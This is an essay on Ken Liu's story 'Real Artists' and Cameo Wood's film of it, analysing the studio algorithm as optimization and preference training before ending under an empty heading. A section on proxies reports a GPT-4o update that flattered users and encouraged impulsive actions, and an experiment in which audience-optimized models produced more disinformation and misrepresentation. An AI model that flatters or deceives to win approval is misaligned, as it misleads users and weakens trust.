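# Ken Liu's "Real Artists" and algorithmically produced art

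## The story, its film version and how it has been read

"Real Artists" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Ken Liu about a young filmmaker who discovers that the studio she loves makes its films by algorithm. Liu moved from Lanzhou, in northwest China, to the United States at 11 and later took a law degree at Harvard. He worked as a software engineer, corporate lawyer and litigation consultant before writing full time, according to The Star's *Silkpunk creator Ken Liu takes on AI, modernity and what it means* (2025). He has won the Nebula, Hugo and World Fantasy awards, and he translated Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* into English.

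The plot depends on two ideas, the emotional curve and the auteur. The emotional curve is the rise and fall of a viewer's feelings during a film. An auteur is a filmmaker, usually the director, whom critics regard as a film's true author. Readers now tend to associate the story with generative AI, which learns from large collections of human work and produces new text, images, music or video. Generative AI reached a mass public about eleven years after Liu's story appeared.

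### The plot

Liu opens *Real Artists* in the middle of a job interview and fills in the rest through flashbacks. The earliest shows Sophia at seven, seeing *The Mesozoic*, the first film from Semaphore Pictures, a Californian animation studio. She will never love a person as much as she loves Semaphore. She watches each of its films hundreds of times, buys them again in every new digital format, and takes film classes in the hope of making something as good. Her own short films embarrass her. A professor encourages her, saying that hating her work only shows she has good taste, that taste is an artist's most valuable tool, and that with enough time her work will catch up with her taste.

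So she goes back to the Semaphore films, takes them apart to see how they work, and begins to notice flaws. She breaks the encryption on her copies, recuts *The Mesozoic* to suit her own idea of it, and cries when she watches the result. Then she puts it online, where it gets several million views in two weeks. When she applies to Semaphore, she leaves the recut off her résumé.

Len Palladon, the studio's creative director and director of *The Mesozoic*, brings up Sophia's illegal re-edit anyway. She expects trouble with the lawyers, but he tells her the re-edit is why he flew her out and asks which of her changes was the best. She answers that Semaphore's films are fantastic if you're a boy, and she made this one fantastic for girls too. Palladon replies that most people at the studio are men and that he has wanted more women "in the process" for years. He adds that a real artist will go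 to any length for a great vision, even if that means reworking what other people have made. On a first reading, both remarks sound like ordinary encouragement.

Sophia signs a stack of strict confidentiality agreements and follows Palladon down hallways where every door is closed. She pictures Lego, bean bag chairs and artists tossing ideas around behind them. Palladon unlocks a projection booth above a small theater, where about thirty people are watching an early version of *The Mesozoic Again*, a film about a boy who meets a dinosaur. Sophia takes it for a test screening. "No, this is how the film is made," he says.

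An algorithm called Big Semi makes the films, running on more than seven thousand processors in the basement. It assembles a rough film from random ideas and stock parts, then shows it to employees while cameras track their faces and pulse. It compares their emotional curves with those of past hits, changes the film, and tries again, on average a hundred thousand times. Palladon calls it the greatest auteur in the history of filmmaking.

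At Semaphore, Sophia would sit in the test audience. Palladon explains that Big Semi can make a film only as good as the people who watch it, so the studio wants viewers who know film history and are emotionally sensitive. They would get eye drops and facial massages for fatigue, and drugs to wipe their short-term memory so that they could see each new version of a film fresh. The professor was right about the value of Sophia's taste, but the studio has no use for her other abilities, and the "process" that needed more women turns out to be watching test screenings. Liu hints that Palladon spends his own days in the test audience too. At the interview he looks pale and tired, as if he never went outdoors, which Sophia had put down to a deadline.

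Sophia has two weeks to decide. On the way to the gate, she asks about the man swinging a hammer over a railroad spike on Palladon's T-shirt. He is John Henry, the laborer of American legend who raced a steam hammer, won, and died of exhaustion right afterward. Palladon says Henry was the last man to try, because the machines got faster every year. Sophia thinks that Big Semi gets better every year too. She closes her eyes and remembers the dark theater of her childhood. The story ends before she answers, with Palladon repeating his remark about what a real artist will do and giving it a new ending, "even if it's just sitting still in a dark room."

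### Publication, and Liu's note of 2012

Liu wrote the story for *TRSF*, a science fiction special from MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Liu (2011) announced it on his website on September 21 of that year, in *"Real Artists" in TRSF*. The collection held twelve new stories and became the first of an annual series, later renamed *Twelve Tomorrows*. It offered its first readers informed guesses about the future, which bears on how people have read "Real Artists" since. Cory Doctorow, another contributor, wrote on his site Craphound that he was commissioned to look at near-future science and technology. In his introduction, reproduced on Fantastic Fiction's *TRSF* page, the editor, Stephen Cass, placed the stories in the tradition of "hard" science fiction, whose writers start from current research and try to portray how technology might advance in a way that futurists and economists can't.

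The science fiction podcast Escape Pod published Liu's *Real Artists* as text and audio in 2013, with the novelist Ann Leckie narrating, and reissued it in 2019. Dutch and Japanese translations followed the English text. Liu then included the story in his second collection, *The Hidden Girl and Other Stories*, in 2020.

Liu's most useful comment on "Real Artists" comes from *Story Notes* (Liu, 2012), where he introduced a different story, "The Perfect Book," which had just appeared in *Analog*. He wrote that he had "long speculated" about the possibility that literary and artistic tastes can be algorithmically determined, and he named "Real Artists" and "Beneath the Language" as earlier examples. According to the Library of Babel Podcast, "Beneath the Language" takes the form of a long magazine article about art and machine learning. "The Perfect Book" features a Book Genome Project that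 Liu modeled on the streaming service Pandora's Music Genome Project, which describes songs by their traits to recommend similar ones. All three stories come from the same conjecture about taste, which Liu applied to films and then to books.

Liu mentioned a second source for "The Perfect Book": his preoccupation with copyright law and with how all creativity is derivative, an act of remixing. He did not connect this with "Real Artists," but it is easy to do so, since the work that gets Sophia her interview is an unlicensed recut of someone else's film, and Big Semi builds its plots from pieces of old ones. Liu also admitted to some sympathy with writers who believe in their own originality, though he suspects they overrate it. He compared this belief to belief in free will, which people seem to need for daily life even if they are more or less determinists. Sophia holds a similar belief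 when she walks into the projection booth, and it is hard to see how she could keep it afterwards.

### Cameo Wood's film

Cameo Wood, a San Francisco filmmaker who had studied medical neuroscience and artificial intelligence, read the story on a plane in 2012. She emailed Liu during the flight to ask for the rights, according to the film's crowdfunding page, Seed&Spark's *Real Artists*. According to Laughlin's *Real Artists Reflects Real World Storytelling of Cameo Wood*, however, she wrote a first draft of the script before checking on the option. Wood shot the twelve-minute film on 35mm stock at the Chabot Space & Science Center, and supporters on Seed&Spark gave $21,896 to finish it. It premiered at the Cinequest festival on March 2, 2017, according to Bartley's *REAL ARTISTS*.

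The script stays close to Liu's story. In *Real Artists*, a review for the website Film Threat, Keller (2018) called it mostly a word-for-word transcription and thought that ironic, given the subject. The obvious change is that Len Palladon becomes Anne Palladon, played by Tamlyn Tomita opposite Tiffany Hines as Sophia. Explaining the decision, Wood told Graveyard Shift Sisters' *#SciFiSunday* (2017) that the original had "an older white man and a young Asian girl," and that she found it more interesting to think about women in positions of power and the pressure on them to make excellent art. She slightly misremembered the story, since Liu's Palladon is in his thirties and Liu gives no ethnicity for either character.

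Wood also added a twist at the end. Keller found it creepy for a moment and then unconvincing, while Bartley thought it clever. Neither reveals the twist, but Bartley links it to *tabula rasa* (blank slate), Liu's term for the drugged test audience, and mentions that Sophia has to let someone change the electronic bracelet on her wrist before the interview. Both details would fit a twist about memory.

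The film played at more than a hundred festivals, according to a press release on PR Newswire (2019). In June 2019 it won a regional Emmy from the Northern California chapter of NATAS, one of nineteen chapters that give such awards. *48th Annual Northern California Area EMMY Award Recipients Announced* (2019) lists the award to Wood as producer in the category for arts and entertainment programs, after a broadcast on the local station KOFY TV 20. The chapter handed out 397 statuettes that night. Accounts of the film usually omit that the award was regional. Escape Pod's notes to the 2019 reissue, for example, call the film only "Emmy Award-winning".

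### Reception, and whether the story was a prediction

Lee Mandelo reviewed *TRSF* within weeks of its publication, in Reactor's *When MIT's Technology Review Does Science Fiction* (2011). The review describes "Real Artists" as a grim but emotionally resonant story about the death of art as a human creation. Mandelo complained of a moderate "info-dump" in the middle, where Liu explains the technology, but admired the line that follows it, "So this is what it's like to fall out of love." Mandelo also read the ending as implying that Sophia accepts the job. The text suggests this but leaves it open. Her last thought is that watching a perfect movie was like living a whole other life, which is a reason to accept, but a moment earlier she was shivering in bright sunshine at the idea that she would never be as good as the machine.

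The least friendly review came nine years later, when Jason Sheehan covered *The Hidden Girl* for NPR in 2020. MPR News carries the text as *'The Hidden Girl' is smart, but not entirely human*. Sheehan found it ironic that a story about algorithms usurping the arts "plays out in an incredibly predictable fashion," down to the stinger at the end. The criticism has some merit, since Liu plants the closing line early and a reader who knows the premise can see the job offer coming. Sheehan also objected that the collection too often presents an argument in threadbare narrative. That is harder to answer for "Real Artists" because much of its middle is exposition, as Mandelo had already noticed. How much this matters probably depends on whether one reads the story for its characters or its idea.

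Reviewers of the film had similar reservations. Patrick Howard, in his Hammer to Nail review *REAL ARTISTS*, thought its ideas developed "only skin deep" but called it a solid pitch for a feature. Keller gave it six stars out of ten and was unimpressed by the premise because AI in 2018 was nowhere near able to reproduce basic narratives. That objection no longer held by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was writing stories for anyone who asked. He made a better point when he suggested that the story may really be about the horror of finding out that your favorite filmmakers are not sharing their souls with you, but manipulating you with craft and rearranged old ideas, rather than about AI. Liu's text supports this reading rather well. When Palladon says that a movie is a machine for generating emotion, Sophia nods because she regards this as basic film theory.

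Other viewers took the film as a forecast. Graveyard Shift Sisters used the phrase "Predicts The Future Of Filmmaking" in a 2017 headline. In June 2023 the podcaster Rod T. Faulkner reissued a 2019 interview with Wood and, in *Episode (193) BackTrack*, called the film "eerily prescient" in light of ChatGPT, Bard and DALL-E (Faulkner, 2023). Few others seem to have discussed the story or the film since 2022.

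Liu would probably decline to be called prescient. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, an essay published in January, Liu (2026) argues that writers always work before the breakthrough that decides which technology wins. In America around 1900, for example, about 40 percent of cars ran on steam, 38 percent on electricity and 22 percent on gasoline, so a sensible observer would have bet on steam or electricity. Gasoline won, and people have since proposed hundreds of plausible reasons why. A writer in that observer's position can only guess at a winner and then build a world that makes the guess look inevitable. Liu argues that metaphors survive, and that people who call Orwell prescient are really praising his skill at making one. He takes the same view of his own fiction, and says that he does not much care whether future artists will really use AI to help their audiences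 dream together.

Liu does not mention "Real Artists" in the essay, and he wrote the story for editors who did want to know how technology might develop. His 2012 note also suggests he thought the conjecture about taste could turn out to be true. So it seems fair to check the story as a forecast, and the result is mixed. Machines do now produce stories and pictures, as Faulkner's examples show. But Big Semi is one company's secret, kept behind locked doors and confidentiality agreements, whereas anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT. In 2023, Sophia could have tried such a tool at home, on her own films, without asking Palladon for a job. If Liu is right about what science fiction is for, this error matters little, and readers should judge the story by how it portrays a trained filmmaker whose employer wants only her reactions.

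## How the algorithm fits a film to its audience

Big Semi relies on Sophia's reactions because it has no other way to distinguish good scenes from bad ones. Liu gives it no politics, personal history or interest in themes or symbols, so every choice about a film is based on measurements of its viewers. He describes the process in enough detail for a reader to write it down as a procedure, try it on small numbers and compare it with systems that researchers and companies have built since.

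### The loop

Each day the algorithm picks ideas at random from a database and joins ones that seem not to belong together, such as cowboys and dinosaurs, or a submarine film and a Mars setting. It uses the emotional curves of proven hits in the same genre as its target. It then assembles a rough plot from pieces of classic films and whatever is popular in web searches, renders it with stock characters and dialogue, and screens the first version, which is usually laughably bad.

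Sixty cameras hang from the theater's ceiling, one for each seat. Software estimates each viewer's pulse, blood pressure and excitement from tiny changes in the blood vessels under the skin. It also tracks the mouth, eyes and eyebrows closely enough to distinguish an amused smile from an affectionate one. Palladon prefers this to questionnaires, which people lie on, and to having viewers press buttons during the film, which makes them self-conscious.

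The measurements give one emotional curve per viewer. Wherever the curves miss the target, the algorithm changes the film. If the tenth minute should be poignant but viewers aren't moved when a hero saves a nest of baby dinosaurs, it tries a family of furry proto-otters instead. A joke that falls flat may become a physical gag or a musical number. The algorithm keeps the changes that bring the curves closest to the target, and after about 100,000 rounds it has a finished film.

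This is optimization, which means changing something repeatedly and keeping the changes that improve a chosen score. Liu gives no formula for the score, but a simple one fits his description. Let $T(t)$ be the target feeling at moment $t$, and let $E_i(t)$ be the measured feeling of viewer $i$ in a test audience of $N$ people. The algorithm then looks for the film with the smallest value of

$$L=\sum_t\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_i(t)-T(t)\right)^2$$

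The formula averages the viewers' curves at each moment, subtracts the target, squares the difference and adds up the squares over the whole film. Squaring penalizes too much feeling as heavily as too little. The averaging is an assumption, since Liu never explains how the algorithm combines thirty curves into one score.

### Who sits in the theater

Suppose a scene should produce a feeling of strength 8 out of 10, and the algorithm has two versions to choose from. Version A scores 8 with men and 2 with women. Version B scores 6 with men and 7 with women.

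| Test audience | Scene A, average | Scene B, average | Closer to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 men, 3 women | 7.4 | 6.1 | A |
| 15 men, 15 women | 5.0 | 6.5 | B |

The two rows differ only in who is watching. With thirty viewers, the choice changes once nine of them are women. This is why Palladon has wanted more women at Semaphore for years, and why a studio full of men made films that Sophia found fantastic for boys. He wants people with taste for the same reason. Someone who has seen a hundred tearful deathbeds will barely react to another, and an audience of such people will push the algorithm toward something fresher. Palladon compares their taste to the fine palate a chef needs for testing dishes, though he keeps some non-artists in the audience so that the studio doesn't lose touch.

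Averaging also hides disagreement, because a scene that thrills half the theater and bores the other half can score the same as one that everybody mildly likes. The algorithm could instead square each viewer's gap before averaging. Scene A's lead in the mostly male theater would then almost disappear (3.6 against 3.7, where lower is better), and replacing one more man with a woman would make B win. So Semaphore could have fixed part of its problem by changing the formula. Neither fix would help if the target were skewed, for example because the studio's mostly male employees had supplied the reactions to the earlier hits.

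### Measuring an audience and predicting one

A hundred thousand screenings of a two-hour film would take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years in one theater running day and night. Semaphore could build more theaters. It could also screen only the scenes that have changed, but a scene's effect depends on what viewers have just watched. A real system would therefore need a model that predicts the audience's curve without a screening.

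When Liu wrote the story, reading a pulse with a cheap camera was new. In *Non-contact, automated cardiac pulse measurements using video imaging and blind source separation* (2010), Poh, McDuff and Picard used an ordinary webcam to detect the faint changes in a face's color as blood flows through it. Their readings came within about three beats per minute of an approved sensor's, according to MIT News, and the method worked on three people at once. Poh hoped to add blood pressure later.

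Poh now works at Google, which has a system that estimates heart rate from eight-second clips taken by a phone's front camera during everyday use. Teasley and Poh (2026), in *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera*, report an average error of 6.09 percent in 101 people after the system discarded low-confidence readings. The error was 7.84 percent for people with the darkest skin, and talking or head movement caused some large errors. Estimating heart rate in a movie theater would probably be harder, because the faces are farther away and the light on them changes with every shot.

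Disney Research used infrared cameras to record viewers' faces in a dark 400-seat theater. *Factorized Variational Autoencoders for Modeling Audience Reactions to Movies* (Deng, Navarathna and colleagues, 2017) draws on more than 150 showings of nine films and over 16 million images of faces. Viewers tended to show similar expressions at the same time, which gives some support to the idea of an audience's emotional curve. The model could reconstruct the rest of a person's reactions from the first 5 percent, more accurately than older methods could with all the data. However, it had learned the shape of each film from other people who had watched it. It could not have predicted reactions to a scene nobody had seen, as Big Semi's stand-in would have to do in every round.

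Recent work addresses this harder problem. *Watching Movies Like a Human* (2026) describes a model that predicts a viewer's emotion moment by moment from recent frames, the last ten seconds of sound and a running summary of the plot. The model makes these predictions without recordings of real viewers. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (2026) presents a test of such predictions in which models must say what a viewer would feel during a given stretch of silent video, and why.

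All of this assumes that faces reveal feelings, which psychologists dispute. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues argued that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion. People often feel angry without scowling, for example, and scowl when they are concentrating. Alan Cowen and colleagues gave the other side some support in 2021, when they analyzed six million videos from 144 countries and found that sixteen kinds of expression turned up in similar situations around the world. But a pattern across millions of clips doesn't mean that a camera can tell what one viewer is feeling.

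Big Semi might work even if the dispute is never settled. If the studio had filmed the audiences of its past hits with the same cameras, the algorithm could match new viewers' expressions to the recorded ones without interpreting either. The finished film would then produce the same expressions in its audience as a hit did, and perhaps the same feelings.

### Videos fitted to viewers in 2026

Several research groups have now joined a video generator to a model of the viewer. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest in form to Big Semi. The program starts with twenty descriptions of a scene and turns them into images, then two-second videos. A model trained on brain scans predicts how strongly a chosen brain region will respond to each video. The program keeps the best 30 percent, mixes their features, changes some at random and repeats. A full search takes 600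 evaluations. Tang and colleagues built the program to study vision and have not yet tested its predictions on people watching the videos.

*From Seeing to Remembering* (Dang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCrafter, a system that rewrites the instructions for a five-second video over twenty rounds. The goal is a video that matches the original request and that viewers are likely to remember, based on a model's predictions of their brain responses. Thirty volunteers later recognized 85 percent of MemCrafter's videos, compared with 77 percent of those from a leading commercial generator. The videos' predicted memorability kept rising over the rounds, but they began to drift slightly from the user's request.

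An emotional curve requires more than one score per video, and here the evidence is weaker. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) ran an earlier version of the brain model behind MemCrafter on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos to test whether its predictions rose at the moments viewers replay. The correlation was 0.058, indistinguishable from zero and no better than that for loudness alone. A more elaborate version seemed to reach 0.47, but a control that ignored the brain predictions did just as well by learning the typical shape of a replay graph. Replaying a moment isn't the same as being moved by it, so this doesn't rule out a stand-in for Big Semi's audience. Sahu and Pandey suspect that the model fails because it learns the typical response and loses the differences between people. That would be a problem for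 Palladon, who hires people for how their reactions differ from the typical ones.

Advertisers can at first do without a stand-in for the audience, because they have plenty of real viewers. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that makes twelve video ads for a product and shows them at random to TikTok users. A video's click rate counts only after at least 1,000 showings. The researchers then pair the best video with the worst and train a model to predict which of two videos will do better. That model guides the training of the system that plans the ads. Like Big Semi, the system can borrow from past successes, by imitating the storytelling of ads that performed well. In live tests, the additional training raised click rates by 2.72 percent.

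### Preference training

ByteDance's method is a form of preference training, which adjusts a generative model so that its output scores higher with human raters or with a model of them. Chatbot developers also use preference training. In the standard version, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score $r$, such that the predicted probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. The generative model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

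Preference training resembles Big Semi in that both turn human reactions into a number and use it to shape the work. The choice of raters matters for the same reason as the choice of people in Semaphore's theater. But Big Semi improves one film at a time, whereas preference training changes the generative model, which can then write for millions of people without testing its work on an audience. The reward model also removes the 23-year problem, but it means optimizing for an estimate of people's reactions.

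Big Semi also differs in having a target to hit. A scene that should score 8 gains nothing from scoring 10, and a film can have quiet or sad stretches because the target curve has them. Preference training usually pushes the score as high as it will go, so engineers add penalties to limit this. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on click rates to write ads for Meta. Its training penalized drifting too far from the starting model, and also length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7 percent higher than with a model trained only to imitate good ads.

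### How a proxy fails

Clicks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. Meta's advertisers mostly want sales, but sales are too rare to give a clear signal, so Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks. Big Semi's proxy is the measured curve. Semaphore wants people to love the film and tell their friends, and Palladon assumes they will if their faces and pulses follow the right curve for two hours.

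A proxy that works well for ordinary choices can work badly under heavy optimization. Suppose each version's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of about the same width. If the studio makes 100,000 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, about half of that version's lead over an average one will be error. The film will still be good, but not as good as its score suggests. The problem is worse when a simple trick reliably raises the score. If the target calls for racing hearts at minute ninety, a sudden loud bang may work as well as danger to a character the audience loves, and a search with no preconceptions will find the bang. Palladon says viewers with taste protect the studio from easy laughs and mawkish sentiment, but they can do this only if their distaste shows on their faces.

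OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

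OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, although none of them measured flattery, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the test results and user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. Semaphore couldn't have acted on such a warning, because it records its experts' reactions and never asks for their opinions. It would count a viewer who laughs at a scene as a success, even if the viewer thinks less of the scene a minute later.

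El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the same pressure in an experiment. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real source material. Twenty simulated readers, each a chatbot with its own persona, compared two versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions and, in a second variant, also on the readers' stated reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

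Qwen's social media posts gained the most. After the second kind of training, they won 57.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, an increase of 188.6 percent from a small base. For Llama's sales pitches, the same training raised the share that misrepresented the product from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Across both models, both kinds of training and five measures of harm, eighteen of twenty rates rose. The two exceptions were the disinformation rates for Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the posts won more often after training. So a model can get better at pleasing an audience without deceiving it more, although in this experiment the two usually increased together.

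Simulated readers may be easier to fool than people, so El and Zou also checked Llama's sales pitches with human participants, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. This was the only task they checked with people.

### Testing on audiences before Big Semi

Artists have long tested their work on audiences. Comedians drop the jokes that get no laughs, and the Marx Brothers took scenes from *A Night at the Opera* on tour before filming them in 1935. Paramount replaced the ending of *Fatal Attraction* after test audiences disliked the original. Jiang and colleagues could train their model partly because advertisers were already testing several human-written versions of the same ad. Sophia mentions test screenings when Palladon asks how a filmmaker can know what an audience feels, though she privately blames such screenings for the "pap" other studios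 produce.

This is a good defense of using feedback, and it makes Big Semi look less alien, but it works less well for 100,000 rounds of feedback. A comedian might try a joke a few dozen times, which gives them little chance to find tricks that exploit the measurement, and they can keep a joke that bombs if they think it's worth telling. Big Semi has no reason to keep a scene that scores badly. A studio could provide one by giving a director a veto, much as ByteDance added a second model, trained on human judgments, to catch clickbait that viewers click on anyway.

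Big Semi is designed to produce certain feelings in a certain order over two hours, and then the film ends, so it would be a mistake to read the story as being about addictive apps. A feed that maximizes time spent has no natural end, and it can succeed by keeping people watching things they don't enjoy. Sophia did watch each Semaphore film hundreds of times, but nothing in Big Semi's feedback loop measures or rewards rewatching.

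## Who is the author, and is the machine creative?

When Palladon calls Big Semi the greatest auteur in the history of filmmaking, he is drawing a conclusion from his idea of what a film is. Liu leaves the reader to supply most of the steps, which are roughly these:

1. A film is a machine for producing emotion.
2. So the best film is the one that produces the intended emotions most exactly.
3. Big Semi does this better than any person.
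4. Whoever makes the best films is the greatest auteur.

The story assumes the third step. The second follows from the first only if a film's sole purpose is to produce emotion. Palladon believes this, and says that the emotional curve is the only thing that stays with viewers after they leave the theater. Yet Sophia can recite every line of the Semaphore films from memory. If only the curve mattered, any other film with the same curve would be just as good, whatever it was about.

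The word "intended" is also a problem. The target comes from earlier hits, so nobody at Semaphore has to decide that the tenth minute of this film should be poignant.

### Arousing a feeling and finding one out

The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood attacked a theory very like Palladon's in *The Principles of Art* (1938), 73 years before Liu wrote the story. As Collingwood described it, psychologists of the time believed that an audience reacts to stimuli, and that the artist's business is to know which reactions people want and supply the stimuli that produce them. He traced this view back to Plato and Aristotle and thought it confused art with craft. By craft he meant work toward an end that the maker can specify beforehand, as a joiner knows the measurements of a table before building it. Making people laugh or cry on purpose is a craft in this sense. He called it amusement when the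 maker arouses the feeling purely for enjoyment.

In Collingwood's account, an artist starts without knowing what the work will express. At first the artist feels only a disturbance and can say only, "I feel ... I don't know what I feel." The artist finds out what the feeling is by expressing it in words, paint or music, so the work can't aim at a target emotion. Big Semi, by contrast, has a target emotion before it has a plot.

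Collingwood also explained why a craft can accept substitutes. Someone who wants to produce a certain kind of feeling can always, in principle, replace one means with another of the right kind, but a similar fear is no use to someone trying to get clear about a particular one. Big Semi's swap of baby dinosaurs for proto-otters closely fits this account of craft, since either animal will do if it makes the scene poignant.

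Collingwood's theory of art as expression excludes too much to serve as a definition of art. He held that no artist, as an artist, can set out to write a comedy, because that would mean choosing the emotion in advance. Yet Alfred Hitchcock told François Truffaut that in *Psycho* he was directing the viewers and playing them like an organ, and Truffaut's circle of critics, who made the idea of the auteur famous, considered Hitchcock a prime example. Collins writes in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression* that theories defining art as expression have largely fallen out of favor. Dilworth (2004) argues in *Artistic Expression as Interpretation* that Collingwood's version can't even account for genuinely creative work.

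But the case against Palladon needs only part of Collingwood's theory. He accepted that one work can be both art and amusement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* gives Shakespeare as an example. He denied that a work is art because it succeeds in producing the planned effect. If he was right about that, a film can match its curve perfectly without that settling how good it is.

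Unlike Collingwood, Liu uses "craft" to mean the skill an artist gains through study and practice. He told NTU (2025) that craft fundamentally distinguishes human art. Collingwood also thought the best art needs such skill and denied only that skill is enough, so the two disagree less than their vocabulary suggests.

### Choices and intention

Ted Chiang, another American science fiction writer, gives two reasons to resist Palladon's conclusion. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) proposes that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer makes about 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story. Someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100, and the generative model has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them.

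The number of choices involved is a weak argument against calling Big Semi an artist, because it adjusts every prop, camera angle and line of dialogue over 100,000 rounds. In Chiang's own best example, the director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, to arrive at twenty for a gallery exhibition. Chiang accepts that a person who works with such fine control can deserve to be called an artist. But Miller could look at an image and see what was wrong with it, whereas Big Semi measures only how far the audience's curve lies from the target.

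Chiang's other reason is that art is communication, which requires someone who wants to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you," he writes, but it feels nothing and desires nothing. Liu settles the matter for Big Semi, if not for chatbots, by stating that it doesn't think. A defender could use a weaker definition of intention, by which a system intends whatever it adjusts its behavior to bring about. Big Semi would then intend the curve, but it still wouldn't intend to say anything about friendship and family, the supposed subject of *The Mesozoic Again*.

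An auteur must meet a higher standard still. In 1962 the American critic Andrew Sarris, who brought the idea to the United States, required technical competence, a recognizable personality, and an inner meaning that comes from the tension between that personality and the material. Big Semi is competent, but the nearest thing to a personality in Semaphore's films is that they work better for boys, and this comes from the men in the theater. So Palladon's fourth step, from making excellent films to being an auteur, fails too.

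In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang also imagined a machine that makes a deeply moving new image every time someone presses a button. He doubts that anyone could respond to every image with rapture, because knowing that another is one press away makes each of them disposable. He concludes that part of a painting's value lies in what the viewer knows about how it came to exist. Sophia's experience fits this rather well, since she falls out of love with *The Mesozoic* during her interview even though the film itself doesn't change.

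Palladon could answer that confidentiality agreements keep the public from knowing who made the film. That defense is awkward for someone who judges films entirely by people's reactions, since it implies that the reactions may depend on a false belief about authorship.

### Art without an author

Perhaps a film doesn't need an author. The French critic Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" (1967) that a text is a fabric of quotations from the surrounding culture, and that its unity lies in the reader rather than in the writer's intentions. His description of a text could almost apply to Big Semi's recycled plots.

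Liu has some sympathy with this view. He told the podcast Manifold in February 2025 that readers who take from a story something he never had in mind are "not wrong." He also gave the example of scholar's rocks, stones eroded into interesting shapes that people in East Asia have long contemplated. If a natural object can give someone a deep aesthetic experience, Liu sees nothing strange about having one with the output of a language model.

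This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only an intended object can move us. It doesn't support Palladon's view, because we can find a rock beautiful without considering erosion the greatest sculptor in history. Barthes wanted to abolish the author's authority over the text, so he would probably not have called an algorithm the author instead.

Semaphore's films also leave viewers less freedom of interpretation than an eroded rock does. Erosion shapes the rock without measuring anyone's reactions, and a person looking at it can find whatever they like in it, while Palladon wants a film to lead the audience "by the nose." Barthes described the reader as someone without history, biography or psychology. Semaphore's memory drugs go some way toward producing such a person, but Palladon hires people like Sophia for their histories.

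### Five candidates

In the ordinary sense, an author intends the result and makes the choices that produce it. On most films, many people share both tasks, and they can at least talk to one another about what they are making. At Semaphore, Big Semi makes nearly all the choices but intends at most to produce a particular emotional curve in the audience.

Semaphore's engineers intend to produce a hit, but they don't know what it will be. In a comparison from Chiang's interview, a person types a plot idea into a kiosk, and a hidden librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the person isn't the book's author, and Semaphore's engineers don't even supply a plot idea.

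However, some artists work by writing rules. Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and he said in 1967 that the idea becomes a machine that makes the art. If the engineers had exhibited Big Semi itself, they would have had a good claim to be its authors, but Semaphore hides the machine and sells the films.

Palladon's credit as director of *The Mesozoic* may rest on the same confusion. He is in his thirties. Sophia saw the film at seven and now has references from her film professors, so he can't have been much older than 25 when it came out. He had also helped write the studio's first software, and Liu never says how much directing he did.

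The test audience influences every scene but decides nothing. Collingwood distinguished expressing an emotion from betraying it. A frightened person who turns pale and stammers betrays fear but doesn't understand it any better by doing so. Semaphore's cameras record the emotion that audience members betray, even in their blood vessels.

Collingwood thought an audience could share in making a work. He wrote that artists look for agreement on the faces of their audience, and he complained that this collaboration was impossible in the cinema. His remedy was a small, stable audience that attends rehearsals, knows what the company is trying to do and feels responsible for its successes and failures. Palladon's staff in "Real Artists" see only unfinished versions of a film, and they take drugs so that they won't remember them.

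The makers of the earlier hits chose what went into their own films. Big Semi copies the sequence of emotions they worked out, along with parts of their plots. Collingwood would have counted them as collaborators, as he counted Kyd and Marlowe as Shakespeare's. But they chose nothing for *The Mesozoic Again* and probably don't know they contributed to it.

That leaves Sophia, who meets both conditions for her re-edit. She knew what she wanted to change, made the cuts and judged the result herself. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), Chiang says that film differs from writing because a budget determines what is possible. Sophia got around that limit by borrowing a studio's footage. Collingwood would have approved, since he told artists to "steal with both hands" and suggested that a poet who feels superior to a rival should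 rewrite the rival's poems and publish the improved version. Sophia didn't make the images, but she is the author of the re-edit in the way an editor or adapter can be.

### Who would own the films

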